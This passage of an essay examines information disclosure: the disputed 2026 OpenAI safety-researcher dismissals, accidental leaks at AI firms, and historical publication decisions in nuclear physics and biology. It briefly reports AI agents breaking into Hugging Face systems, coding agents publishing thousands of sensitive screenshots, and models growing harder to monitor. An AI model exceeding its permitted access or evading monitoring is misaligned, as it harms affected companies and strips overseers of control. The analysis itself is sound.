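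OpenAI has not identified the policies or the information involved. When TechCrunch asked which policies the three had violated, the company did not answer directly, according to *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), Bot Mutiny's 11 October summary of the coverage. By then, Bot Mutiny had found no report of an outside review that tested either side's account. METR, which knows what Korbak told it, declined to comment on the dismissals to NPR. Korbak and colleagues also mention a rumour inside OpenAI about a shared board-level memo. They say the company never raised it with them, so they have had no chance to respond.

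### Whether the recipients were entitled to the information

OpenAI chose METR as its investigator, which entitled METR to some of the company's secrets, but not necessarily to everything Korbak told it. An employee may have permission to discuss an incident but not the design of an unreleased model, and the two can be hard to separate when investigators want to know why a model behaved as it did. Korbak knew about both, because he had also studied why newer models were harder to monitor. Nothing made public shows that he shared more than he should have, and OpenAI has not said whether that was its complaint.

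Balesni's recipients are harder to assess because the letter describes them only as "external parties". Work on commitments between companies would presumably involve talking to rivals, who could benefit from a capability insight in a way that METR could not. He says that senior people supported the project, but the public accounts do not establish whether they also approved each document.

No one has described an official role for the three outside researchers in the 2024 case. Aschenbrenner defended sharing a draft with them by saying that colleagues often did the same. His security memo, by contrast, went to board members, whose job is to oversee the company. If his account is right, he was warned for bypassing his managers, which a company may dislike but which is not a leak.

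Wang was the unintended recipient of the email and, as far as the public accounts show, did not send it to anyone. By her account, the company had failed to revoke her access to the inbox, and she was at worst careless with it.

### Whether the content could do harm

The planning date in Aschenbrenner's document seems to have been confidential at most, not hazardous. His security memo might have been more dangerous, because a description of weak defences could help a spy. It needed careful handling, but the board could hardly fix the weaknesses without hearing about them.

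The material on monitorability may have been both hazardous and useful to outsiders. A rival who learned a technique that makes a model more capable but harder to monitor could build a similar model. But outside researchers need to know that models are becoming harder to monitor. Balesni's account of removing sensitive details suggests that he was trying to share that fact without the technique. People outside OpenAI would need the documents to tell whether he removed enough.

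Details of the Hugging Face break-in could also have helped attackers, at least until the companies fixed the weaknesses involved. But METR could not explain the agents' behaviour without knowing what they had done. If Korbak had told the investigators as little as possible, he would have been safer from a charge of leaking, but he might have weakened the investigation.

### Whether the rules were clear

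OpenAI calls the policies that the three violated in 2026 "clear". Korbak and colleagues say that nobody had dealt with anything like the Hugging Face investigation before, and that internal policies "were being developed in real time". Both statements could be true, because a company can have a clear rule against sharing research secrets without approval and still leave staff unsure what they may tell an investigator it has invited in. The letter asks OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which suggests its authors found the existing guidance inadequate.

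The general rule was similarly hard to apply to specific cases in 2024. That June, after a group of current and former AI company staff asked for more freedom to disclose risks, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected that releasing a lab's confidential information could be "outright dangerous". In his post, which thezvi reproduces, he described an unofficial understanding that staff could worry about AI in public as much as they liked, with "Just one red line": they must not break trust by sharing confidential information. That rule is easy to follow when a file is marked secret, but less helpful for deciding whether a planning date is confidential if outsiders could work it out from a published target.

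The policies in force at the time would show which side is closer to the truth. OpenAI could publish them without revealing any research, perhaps with examples of approved and forbidden contact. Until it does, outsiders can't verify OpenAI's claim that the rules were clear or the researchers' claim that they followed them.

### Whether they checked first or hid anything

All four people who have told their stories describe taking some precaution. Aschenbrenner removed sensitive passages, Balesni did the same and kept his managers informed, Korbak tried to follow the policies of the time, and Wang asked for her access to end. Some of these precautions are better evidence of discretion than others. Someone who decides alone which passages to remove relies on the same judgement that might be wrong about whether to share the document at all, while asking someone else first brings in a second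 opinion.

By that standard, Balesni's account is the strongest of those that involve sharing, provided his managers knew what he was sending and to whom. "Checked in" could mean they approved each document, or only that they knew he was working on the project. Aschenbrenner consulted colleagues about his security memo, but the published summaries of his interview do not mention anyone approving the planning document before he sent it. Korbak's account does not mention anyone approving particular disclosures, though someone whose job is to answer an investigator's questions cannot seek approval for every sentence.

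Concealment would count heavily against any of them, because people who think they are allowed to share something have little reason to hide it. Wang wrote that "None of this was hidden", and if she did report the email within minutes, her employer's records should show it. OpenAI came closest to alleging concealment when it accused Aschenbrenner of being unforthcoming, but he says he had only forgotten some names that the document's sharing settings would have shown. The company has not publicly accused any of the other three of hiding what they did. Its phrase "pattern of misconduct" might include concealment or mean several small breaches of procedure.

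### Whether safety advocacy played a part

Bot Mutiny notes, citing CNBC, that in September all three had posted about safety concerns or called for AI companies to pace their work. Wang believes the message to remaining staff is that they could be next if they raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups. Balesni calls the stated reasons a pretext.

Speaking up does not seem to have been enough to get someone fired. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition in favour of pacing AI development, and there are no reports of mass dismissals among them. Unlike most of the other signatories, Korbak and Balesni had close contact with outside safety groups, but a real breach would most likely have happened through that contact. The facts therefore fit both OpenAI's explanation and that of Korbak and Balesni.

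An employer can also punish a real breach more harshly because the person has been troublesome. Aschenbrenner describes something like this when he says the memo turned a warning into a dismissal. To test such a claim, an investigator would have to compare OpenAI's treatment of the dismissed researchers with its treatment of employees who broke the same rules but had not criticised the company. OpenAI has released no such comparison for either episode, and the researchers could not make one from outside.

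### Disputed sharing and disclosure for gain

These disputes differ from cases in which someone takes information for personal advantage. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for taking confidential material about the company's AI technology while involved with Chinese technology firms. *Wired* reported that OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential information to bet on prediction markets.

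Neither case depended on whether an outside safety researcher needed the information. Ding's prosecutors also had to prove their case in open court, whereas OpenAI has accused the safety researchers without publishing its evidence. Hiring checks on an applicant's debts, outside business interests and honesty might catch a future thief but not a loyal employee who misjudges how much to tell an evaluator.

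### What dismissals reveal about discretion

An employer that investigates a suspected breach controls most of the evidence, including the messages, access logs and policies. It may have good reasons not to publish this evidence, such as the privacy of other staff and the risk of repeating a leak, but an employer with a weak case can give the same reasons. Dismissed employees can speak more freely about themselves, but they have reputations to defend and may have lost access to the records that would support them. They may also leave out details that they are still bound to keep secret.

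An employer is also more likely to find a violation if it searches more of an employee's messages. Suppose, for illustration, that a typical employee has a 10% chance each month of breaking some rule about information, usually in a trivial way. A search through one month of messages would catch 10% of employees, but a search through a year of messages would catch 72% (1 − 0.9^12). Two people who behave identically can therefore end up with very different records if the company searches only one of them. Aschenbrenner says that investigators went through all his communications. There is no public information about how OpenAI's 2026 investigation began or whether the company searched anyone else's messages as thoroughly.

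Most breaches probably never reach the news. The employer has to notice the breach and consider it serious enough for dismissal, and then a journalist has to hear about it. Even if all five dismissals followed real breaches, they would be weak evidence of how common such breaches are among staff. If OpenAI noticed 20% of breaches, dismissed someone for a quarter of those, and the press learned of half the dismissals, five reported cases would imply 200 breaches. If it noticed 80%, dismissed someone for half of those, and the press learned of every dismissal, five cases would imply only about a dozen. Both sets of numbers are invented, and the reports don't show which is closer to the truth.

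The reports also do not count the times when staff told an evaluator too little. Korbak and colleagues say that the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. If so, the damage would be the warnings staff never gave and the questions they never answered.

These cases show that experienced safety staff and their employer can disagree about whether a disclosure was part of the job or a breach of trust. They also show why dismissal is a poor measure of whether a hiring test identifies discreet people. A test that predicted dismissals perfectly might be identifying people who share information recklessly, people who annoy their managers, or people whose work puts them in frequent contact with outsiders.

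## Case reports: accidental exposures at AI companies and their suppliers

The disputes at OpenAI were mostly about information that people had chosen to share. AI companies also lose control of information by accident. These accidents are easier to study than contested dismissals because outsiders often find the exposed material and can examine it themselves.

The accidents have three main causes. The first is a personal lapse that a careful colleague would have avoided, such as publishing a file with a password in it. The second is a wrong default setting, which makes information public unless someone changes it. The third is a missing check, so nothing catches an ordinary slip before the information becomes public. These causes often combine, so it helps to ask whether the information would still have got out if a more discreet person had been doing the same job.

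### Access keys in public code

In early 2025 an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left an API key in a settings file and published the file on the code-sharing site GitHub. An API key is a long password that lets a program use a company's AI models, and this one gave access to at least 60 private models, according to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025). xAI seemed to have trained some of them on data from SpaceX and Tesla, two of Musk's other companies.

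GitGuardian, a security firm that scans GitHub for exposed passwords and keys, detected this key on 2 March and automatically emailed the employee. The key still worked almost two months later, when an independent researcher, Philippe Caturegli, announced that he had found it. On 30 April GitGuardian's staff spent hours looking for a contact at xAI. Twelve hours after they wrote to the company, xAI asked them to resubmit the report through its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws. The file and the key were gone a few hours later. Neither account reports any misuse of the key.

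The employee presumably knew the key was secret, so publishing it was carelessness rather than a misjudgement about what to share. GitGuardian wrote that such leaks happen to every company and that "we can't blame xAI or its developers". The two-month delay is harder to excuse. The first warning went to a single person, and xAI had no other check that caught the problem.

On 13 July 2025, Marko Elez, an employee of the US government's cost-cutting office, DOGE, published a script containing a key to at least 52 xAI models, according to CPO Magazine's *Controversial DOGE Employee Inadvertently Published API Key*. The script reportedly came down soon after GitGuardian emailed him, but the key still worked the next day, so anyone who had copied it could still use it. Randolph Barr, head of security at the firm Cequence, told the magazine that even trusted, technically trained people make this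 mistake. He said that scanning tools can detect it and that other tools prevent it by keeping keys out of code.

This second leak offers some support for selecting people for discretion. Elez had previously emailed unencrypted spreadsheets of personal information to two colleagues, and another security specialist, Gabrielle Hempel, asked why someone with a record of breaking security policy still had access to federal systems. Employers can reasonably consider an earlier lapse with sensitive data, but doing so would not have helped with the xAI employee unless that person had a similar record, and nobody has reported one.

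### Settings that make files public

On 26 March 2026 the magazine *Fortune* told Anthropic that outsiders could open nearly 3,000 unpublished files linked to its blog. Many were discarded logos and banners. Nolan reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (2026) that the files also included a draft about an unreleased model, which Anthropic described as its most capable yet, and details of a private event for European chief executives. The title of one image mentioned an employee's parental leave.

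Anthropic's website software made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private. The company blamed "human error" in its setup of the software, which came from an outside supplier. iter.ca's *How the Claude Mythos leak happened* explains that the supplier lets anyone read a customer's published content without logging in unless the customer turns this off, which Anthropic had not done. The leaked draft dated from 13 March, so it may have been readable for almost two weeks.

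Deleting the draft did not fix the problem, because the software kept old versions that the iter.ca post's author could still read. The author emailed Anthropic at 10 p.m. and got a reply nine minutes later. By the next morning, the company required a login for all access. The known harm was mostly to Anthropic's control over its own announcements. The company said the files did not involve customer data or its AI systems.

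Someone who uploaded a draft and saw no page for it on the website could reasonably have assumed that it was private. Even a discreet person may well not have known enough about the software to realize that it wasn't. Whoever set up the software was better placed to prevent the leak, and could have done so by changing one setting, however forgetful everyone else was.

In a larger case, made public in November 2026, security researchers at Claroc found more than 35,000 apps that anyone could open without signing in, all made with Grok Build, a coding agent from Musk's AI business. The exposed material included 3,784 medical exams and Navy contractor data, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Exposed 3,784 Medical Exams and Navy Contractor Data* (2026), and the apps later went offline. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok Build coding agent is leaking a serious amount*, blamed the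 default options. Some makers presumably wanted their apps to be public, so not all 35,000 were mistakes. Still, when many unconnected people expose private data in the same way, the default setting is a better explanation than the character of each person.

After users' ChatGPT conversations appeared in search results in 2025, OpenAI said the feature responsible had created "too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things they didn't intend to" (Fortune, 2025).

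### A release that nothing stopped

Five days after *Fortune* alerted it to the files, Anthropic mistakenly published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. The leak contained around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files, according to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026). A security researcher, Chaofan Shou, found the code in a public release of the tool on 31 March and posted about it on X. People had copied all of it to GitHub within hours, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026).

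The release made the code public because it contained a source map, a file that lets programmers trace a finished program back to the code they wrote. Trend Micro, a security company, explains that Anthropic's build tool makes these files by default and that the project's list of files to leave out did not mention them.

Anthropic said that no customer data or passwords had leaked. But rivals could now study the software that controls how the model uses other tools. Some of what makes Claude Code capable lies in that software, so the leak gave away a capability insight as well as a company secret. Anthropic withdrew the release and sent GitHub legal notices against the copies. In response, GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories (project folders), and PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that at least one of them contained none of the leaked code.

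Accounts differ on how people contributed to the exposure. Roy Paz, a researcher at LayerX Security, thought someone had taken a shortcut around the normal safeguards, but Anthropic denied this. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote that a manual step "should have been better automated" and that such mistakes are "never an individual's fault", according to ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated*. He said his team had already improved the automation and that more changes were coming.

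A more careful employee would have prevented the leak if Paz is right, but if Anthropic is right, an employee could have followed the procedure and still published the code. Cherny's "never" is too strong as a general rule, but history supports Cherny in this case, since an early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in a similar way in February 2025. After a second such leak, Anthropic had more to gain from changing the release process than from replacing whoever was on duty.

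Some accidental exposures happen without an employee publishing anything. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) describes how AI coding agents put more than 13,000 images into public repositories, exposing customer records and unreleased features. An employee who reviewed everything an agent did might have caught this, but companies use agents partly to avoid such close supervision, so the agents need limits of their own on where they can publish.

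### People who got past the safeguards

Two cases at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) are stronger evidence that choosing the right people matters, because the default safeguards were sound and someone got past them.

When Madhu Gottumukkala joined CISA in May 2025, soon becoming its acting director, its parent department did not let employees use ChatGPT. He requested and received special access. Mediaite's *Trump's Cyber Chief Uploaded Sensitive Files To ChatGPT* reports that he uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version that summer, setting off several security alerts and an internal review. Samsung employees had made a similar mistake with company code in 2023. IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal* reports CISA's reply that he had used ChatGPT under an authorised temporary exception, that he last used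 it in mid-July, and that the agency still blocked it by default. Even with permission to use a tool, an official needs discretion to decide which documents are safe to put into it, and a more discreet one would probably have left these out.

In the other case, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that an employee of Nightwing, a government contractor, kept a public GitHub repository named "Private-CISA" full of the agency's passwords and keys. Some of the keys gave high-level access to three of the agency's cloud accounts. GitHub normally stops users from publishing such secrets, but the employee had switched that protection off. Caturegli, who also examined this leak, suspected that the employee was using the repository to move files between a work laptop and a home computer.

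The repository dated from November 2025 and stayed up until mid-May 2026, when GitGuardian noticed it. The owner did not respond to the firm's alerts, so a GitGuardian researcher contacted KrebsOnSecurity. The cloud keys worked for another 48 hours after the repository came down. CISA said it had no indication that anyone had compromised sensitive data, and promised further safeguards. A more careful contractor would almost certainly have prevented this leak. CISA could also have reduced the danger, for instance by using keys that expired quickly.

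### What careful hiring can prevent

In several of these cases, an ordinary conscientious employee could have made the same mistake. Hiring more careful people will reduce such mistakes, but a good check can prevent more of them. Suppose a team publishes 100 software releases, each with a 1% chance of including a secret file. The chance of at least one leak is 63%. If the team hired people who made half as many mistakes, the chance would fall to 39%. If it kept its existing staff and added an automatic check that stopped 95% of the mistakes, the chance would fall to about 5%.

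Employers can also limit leaks by holding less information. Landymore (2026) reports in *Meta's Program That Spies on Every Employee's Computer Just Blew Up* that a Meta programme that gathered data from employees' computers to train AI caused a leak inside the company in June 2026. Those employees could not protect data that the company had already collected, however discreet they were.

These cases may make tools seem more capable than they are. Security firms constantly scan GitHub for exposed keys, so they find the kind of leak that software can detect. Nobody scans dinner conversations or misdirected emails, so those leaks are less likely to reach the news, and personal care may matter more for them.

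Tools also depend on people. If the check in the example only sent warnings, and staff ignored half of them, the chance of a leak would be 41%, slightly higher than with careful staff and no check. The xAI key stayed live for two months after GitGuardian's first warning, and the Nightwing employee turned off a working safeguard. People also have to notice when a safeguard is missing, ideally before anything leaks.

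An employer therefore still has reason to care who handles its secrets. But preventing or containing most of these accidents required reliability in reading warnings, leaving protections on and promptly cancelling exposed keys. Security training tries to teach these habits. An interview that tests a candidate's judgement about what to publish could easily fail to reveal that the candidate lacks them.

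The people who found the leaks needed that broader judgement more than those who caused them. The iter.ca blogger told Anthropic privately that the old drafts were still readable, and published the details after the company had fixed the problem. Shou's public post about Claude Code drew millions of views. A private message first might have given Anthropic time to withdraw the release before so many people copied it. Private warnings do not always work, however. GitGuardian's email to the xAI employee achieved nothing, and GitGuardian took the matter up again only after Caturegli announced the leak publicly.

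## Case reports: decisions to publish in nuclear physics and biology

A scientist deciding whether to publish a hazardous result has to consider colleagues who could use it, strangers who could misuse it and rivals who may publish first, whereas someone who finds a leaked file usually has only one company to warn. Several of these decisions in physics and biology are documented well enough to show who made them and why, but how much harm they did is much harder to determine.

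### Nuclear fission, 1939–40

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard worried about nuclear chain reactions, in which each split atom sets off others, for more than five years before anyone knew of a material that could sustain one. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Szilard patented his ideas, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and in 1935 proposed that nuclear physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions he had in mind then. They also suspected he wanted the patent for the money.

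In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that scientists in Europe had split uranium. He urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. Both could have sincerely told an interviewer that they were cautious.

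On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival team in Paris, to say that he might later cable a request for secrecy. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later and did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so the French team assumed Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they published their finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons, which a chain reaction needs.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to *Physical Review* the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and Edward Teller argued for holding the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea but said he would accept the majority's wish, and he asked the journal to wait. Bostrom and colleagues would later recommend deferring to the majority in much the same way.

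By the end of March, Szilard and his friends had a workable scheme. Physicists would still send papers to journals, which would record who had made each discovery first but delay printing. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Niels Bohr went along with the plan, though he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts. Two prominent British physicists supported it and a group in Washington promised to cooperate, but the French still had to agree.

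Joliot refused in early April to withhold publication. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists. His team thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all, and that nuclear power would come sooner. They needed credit for discoveries to raise money for work on nuclear power. They could hardly believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia, and they doubted that private manuscripts would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union. A news report had wrongly suggested that Americans had already published the key result. Szilard cabled a correction, but Joliot replied that he would still publish.

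Columbia then released its own papers, so the French team's refusal had undone an agreement that most of the others had accepted. The next French paper came out on 22 April and convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and Weart concludes that the paper set off official research programmes in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

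After war broke out in September, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but the Americans continued. The US government's uranium committee let the physicists decide whether to publish. Szilard withheld a paper of his own, persuaded a graduate student to hold back his thesis, and suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications they needed for their careers. In spring 1940 he asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon, a common material, would work in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, eventually asked him to keep the result secret.

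That June two physicists at Berkeley, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, published a result that pointed towards a new material for bombs. They had not seen its connection with fission. Louis Turner at Princeton had explained the connection in a paper a few weeks earlier, but Szilard had persuaded him to withhold it. McMillan and Abelson were not careless in any ordinary sense, because they had no access to the paper that would have shown them why their own result was sensitive.

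Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin used his place on a National Research Council committee to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His group would circulate sensitive papers to a limited number of researchers and publish them later, with their original dates and a note on the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the system covered all American fission research, without government involvement.

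Szilard had recognised the danger years before Breit, but Breit succeeded partly because he had an official position and German troops were overrunning France, which made editors readier to agree. His committee could also compare papers whose authors did not know about each other's work. An employer who hires people with good judgement still needs to give them someone to consult about a suspected hazard, and that person has to know enough to recognise hazards the author has missed.

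### A gap in the journals

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov wanted his country to resume nuclear research, which had stopped when Germany invaded in 1941. According to a 1995 New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*, he noticed that American journals were no longer printing new papers on nuclear physics. The missing papers were a signalling hazard, because they led him to conclude, correctly, that the Americans had a secret project. He wrote to Stalin in April 1942.

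His letter probably changed little. The reviewer was unsure whether the letter alone would have made a difference, because Soviet spies were supplying far more detail. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway says that a British report showing that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941. Nobody acted on it at first, partly because the German army was approaching the city and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a study of the bomb in September 1942 and made it a crash programme only after Hiroshima.

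Breit's committee did let some harmless papers through. If it had released enough of them to keep the subject in the journals, the gap left by the withheld papers might have been harder to notice. A frontier lab that abruptly stops publishing on one topic gives its rivals a similar clue, so staff who handle secrets have to consider what others could infer from their silence.

Holloway also describes how Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, wondered whether to publish a calculation relevant to a bomb, then published it. The paper became the basis for the memorandum that led to the British project, and two Soviet physicists used it for their own calculations before the German invasion interrupted them.

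### Bird flu, 2011–12

In late 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) reviewed two papers on H5N1, a bird flu that rarely infects people but is often fatal when it does. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin had submitted the other to *Nature*. Both teams had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people.

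*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board had no legal power to stop the papers or demand changes. Editors had ignored official advice before. As Holtcamp (2012) recounts in *One Study, Two Paths*, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a 2005 study of how terrorists could poison the milk supply, although the US health department had asked it not to. The journal argued that the public should know about the danger and that open research makes people safer in the end.

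In December 2011 all 23 members of the board voted to recommend that the journals publish the H5N1 papers without certain details. They wrote, in a statement quoted in *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, that the potential harm of full publication "exceeded the benefits". They wanted to make public that the virus could adapt to spread between mammals, which scientists had not known, but not how to make it do so. Researchers who needed the missing details would get them privately. Both journals and both teams agreed, but *Science* did so on the condition that the government produce a written plan for giving the details to responsible scientists who asked.

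The agreement lasted about three months. At a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The US government then asked the board to review revised versions of the papers. Its members met the authors, heard unpublished data and received a classified briefing. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), they voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

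The majority thought that nobody could readily misuse the revised papers, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. New evidence suggested that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The members also feared that other countries would resent the United States for withholding health information and become less willing to cooperate against a pandemic.

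The six dissenters thought Fouchier's data showed that his altered virus did spread through the air and seemed as dangerous as the original, which was known to be highly lethal in people. They expected little early benefit, because existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible virus before it spread. They also thought that focusing on the laboratory mutations might distract officials from the ones that mattered in nature.

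All 18 voters had access to the same papers, authors and briefings, yet a third still disagreed with the rest about whether the information was dangerous. The reversal also shows the risk of judging a hazard from a manuscript alone. The board voted unanimously in December, but by March it had learned things from the authors that changed most members' minds. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reports Kawaoka's explanation that the board had come to better understand how the work mattered for public health.

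Ken Berns, a member of the board, gave Holtcamp a more practical reason. He said there was no good international system for passing the details to the people who needed them, and "no agency was willing to take it on". The board had chosen to redact the findings and share the details selectively before there was a system for doing so. Some who voted to publish in March may therefore still have preferred redaction in principle. Both the majority and the minority called for a system for controlled access to sensitive findings.

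### Who keeps the withheld part

Unlike the bird flu papers, a study that *Science* published in October 2025 had someone to keep its sensitive details. Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft worked with colleagues elsewhere to test the software that DNA suppliers use to spot dangerous orders. They found that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of harmful proteins that some of the software missed. They warned the suppliers and software makers privately, helped them improve the software, and published afterwards, much as a security researcher would with a software flaw. The improved programs caught far more of the altered versions, though not all.

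Microsoft described this study's tiered release in *When AI Meets Biology*. The study's paper is public, but the more sensitive data and code went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva that considers who is asking for the material and why before granting access. The authors no longer have to decide each request themselves, and a researcher with a legitimate purpose does not need to know them personally.

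Such an arrangement depends on the gatekeeper's judgement and on the discretion of everyone admitted. Suppose the missing bird flu details had gone to 39 people, the number of flu researchers who signed a voluntary pause in H5N1 research in early 2012, and each had a 1% chance of leaking them. The chance of at least one leak would have been 32%, or over 99% with 500 recipients. *Science* had wanted access for all responsible scientists who asked as part of their work, and there could have been many of them. A narrow list protects the information better but leaves out people who might have found a defence, as happened with the botulinum sequence in 2013.

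Controlled access also does nothing about research that nobody recognises as hazardous. Holtcamp gives the example of Arthur Galston, a botany student whose 1943 thesis concerned chemicals that make plants flower sooner. Military researchers later used his findings to develop Agent Orange, the defoliant that American forces sprayed in Vietnam. A reviewer looking for weapons research would probably have approved the thesis, and Galston probably could not have recognised the hazard either.

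### Horsepox, 2018

In 2016 David Evans's team at the University of Alberta, funded by the drug company Tonix, built the horsepox virus from pieces of DNA ordered by post. Horsepox does not infect people, but it is closely related to smallpox, which killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century and no longer exists in nature. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) reports that the aim was a safer smallpox vaccine, and that two leading journals rejected the paper before *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018.

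In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018), Noyce and Evans defended publication. They called the risk "clear, if unquantifiable" but argued that talented scientists could already work out the method from published papers. Anyone trying it would still need advanced training, inside knowledge and facilities that few people have. They also hoped that such techniques would lead to better vaccines and cancer treatments. Before publishing, they obtained a legal review and asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the paper.

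Tom Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argued that the paper on synthesizing horsepox made it easier to recreate smallpox, to which almost nobody is now immune. He quoted Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist who advised the WHO on smallpox research, as saying that the paper contained things he would not have known how to do. Some virologists saw no major advance, but Inglesby still thought it unwise to put the full instructions in one place. The researchers could have studied the virus as a vaccine without publishing how they made it. They may not have needed to make it at all, since the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already had a natural sample and said it would have been willing to share it.

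The CDC's sample weakens the case for the experiment, though Noyce and Evans say that building the virus gave them "commercial freedom to operate", which the CDC's strain might not have given them. The benefit of the vaccine was also doubtful. In *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, Gregory Koblentz (2018) found the scientific case for the vaccine weak and the business case weaker.

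Experts also disagreed about how much the paper would help an attacker. Thiel (2018), in *Synthetic viruses*, saw no major change in the likelihood of smallpox returning, though he had handled the paper for *PLOS ONE* and was partly defending his own decision. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus*, judged that the work would remain too difficult for some kinds of attacker even after publication. DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018) later suggested that the paper might provide extra instruction only to experienced actors, in a sentence they corrected in a published erratum.

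The paper could be dangerous even if it helped only a few experienced people and saved them only a few months of work. Experienced people who have not yet solved the problem are in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", where publication helps most, and they are more likely than amateurs to succeed.

The reviews did not settle the matter either. Evans had suggested that the authorities "may not have fully appreciated the significance" of some steps in the work. Officials could assess only what they understood, and Evans, who understood the work best, wanted to proceed. He sat on the WHO's advisory committee on smallpox research, but Inglesby says the committee learned of the experiment only after it was finished. Noyce and Evans say they had told the WHO about their research interests. Both statements can be true, since describing an interest is different from asking permission for an experiment.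 After several scientists wrote to object, *PLOS ONE*'s publisher consulted an internal committee but did not release that committee's deliberations.

Gregory Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether the synthesis was a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which one scientist in a hundred goes ahead with research that should not be done. His reading partly fits, because if many scientists could have done the work, as Noyce and Evans say, then many had refrained and one team's decision was enough. But the others may have refrained because they lacked funding or interest. The curse concerns people who considered the work and judged it harmful, and nobody has shown how many did.

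The curse can also arise among journals. Inglesby points out that many may reject a paper but "it only requires one willing publication". If each journal had a 20% chance of accepting a hazardous paper, an author would have a 49% chance of getting it published by trying three journals and an 89% chance by trying ten. In a survey that Holtcamp describes, only 7.7% of 155 life-science journals had a written policy on dual-use papers, and one editor seemed to think that "dual use" meant two methods of peer review. Two journals rejected the horsepox paper, but this does not prove that they thought it too dangerous, because editors reject papers for many reasons.

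Inglesby wanted oversight to begin before anyone funded or started an experiment. By the time a paper reaches a journal, many people have read it, and its authors have spent months or years on the work and can hardly be expected to judge it impartially.

### Warnings that attract attention

Kevin Esvelt criticized the publication of the horsepox methods partly because of the news coverage it led to. In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018), he argued that this coverage spelled out the methods' implications and so spread the hazard efficiently. People who would never have opened *PLOS ONE* could learn from a newspaper what the paper made possible. Critics who object in public contribute to this spread even if they are right, and the scientists who wrote privately to the publisher avoided doing so.

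The best evidence that an enemy pays attention to such warnings is the al-Qaeda memo that Bakerlee and Alexanian quote, in which Ayman al-Zawahiri credited Western warnings with drawing al-Qaeda's attention to biological weapons. According to *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* (Pita and Gunaratna, 2009), the memo was among the files on two computers that Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, bought in Kabul. The computers had reportedly been stolen from the office of Muhammad Atef, al-Qaeda's military chief. Al-Zawahiri sent Atef the memo on 15 April 1999, and the two men started a weapons programme the next month.

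Pita and Gunaratna suggest that the warning may have come from William Cohen, the US defence secretary, who used a bag of sugar on television in November 1997 to show how much anthrax could devastate Washington. A photograph of the scene was reportedly found in Afghanistan. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, said instead that al-Qaeda became interested because the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Both explanations may be partly right, since the Tokyo attack could have prompted some of the Western warnings that Zawahiri noticed.

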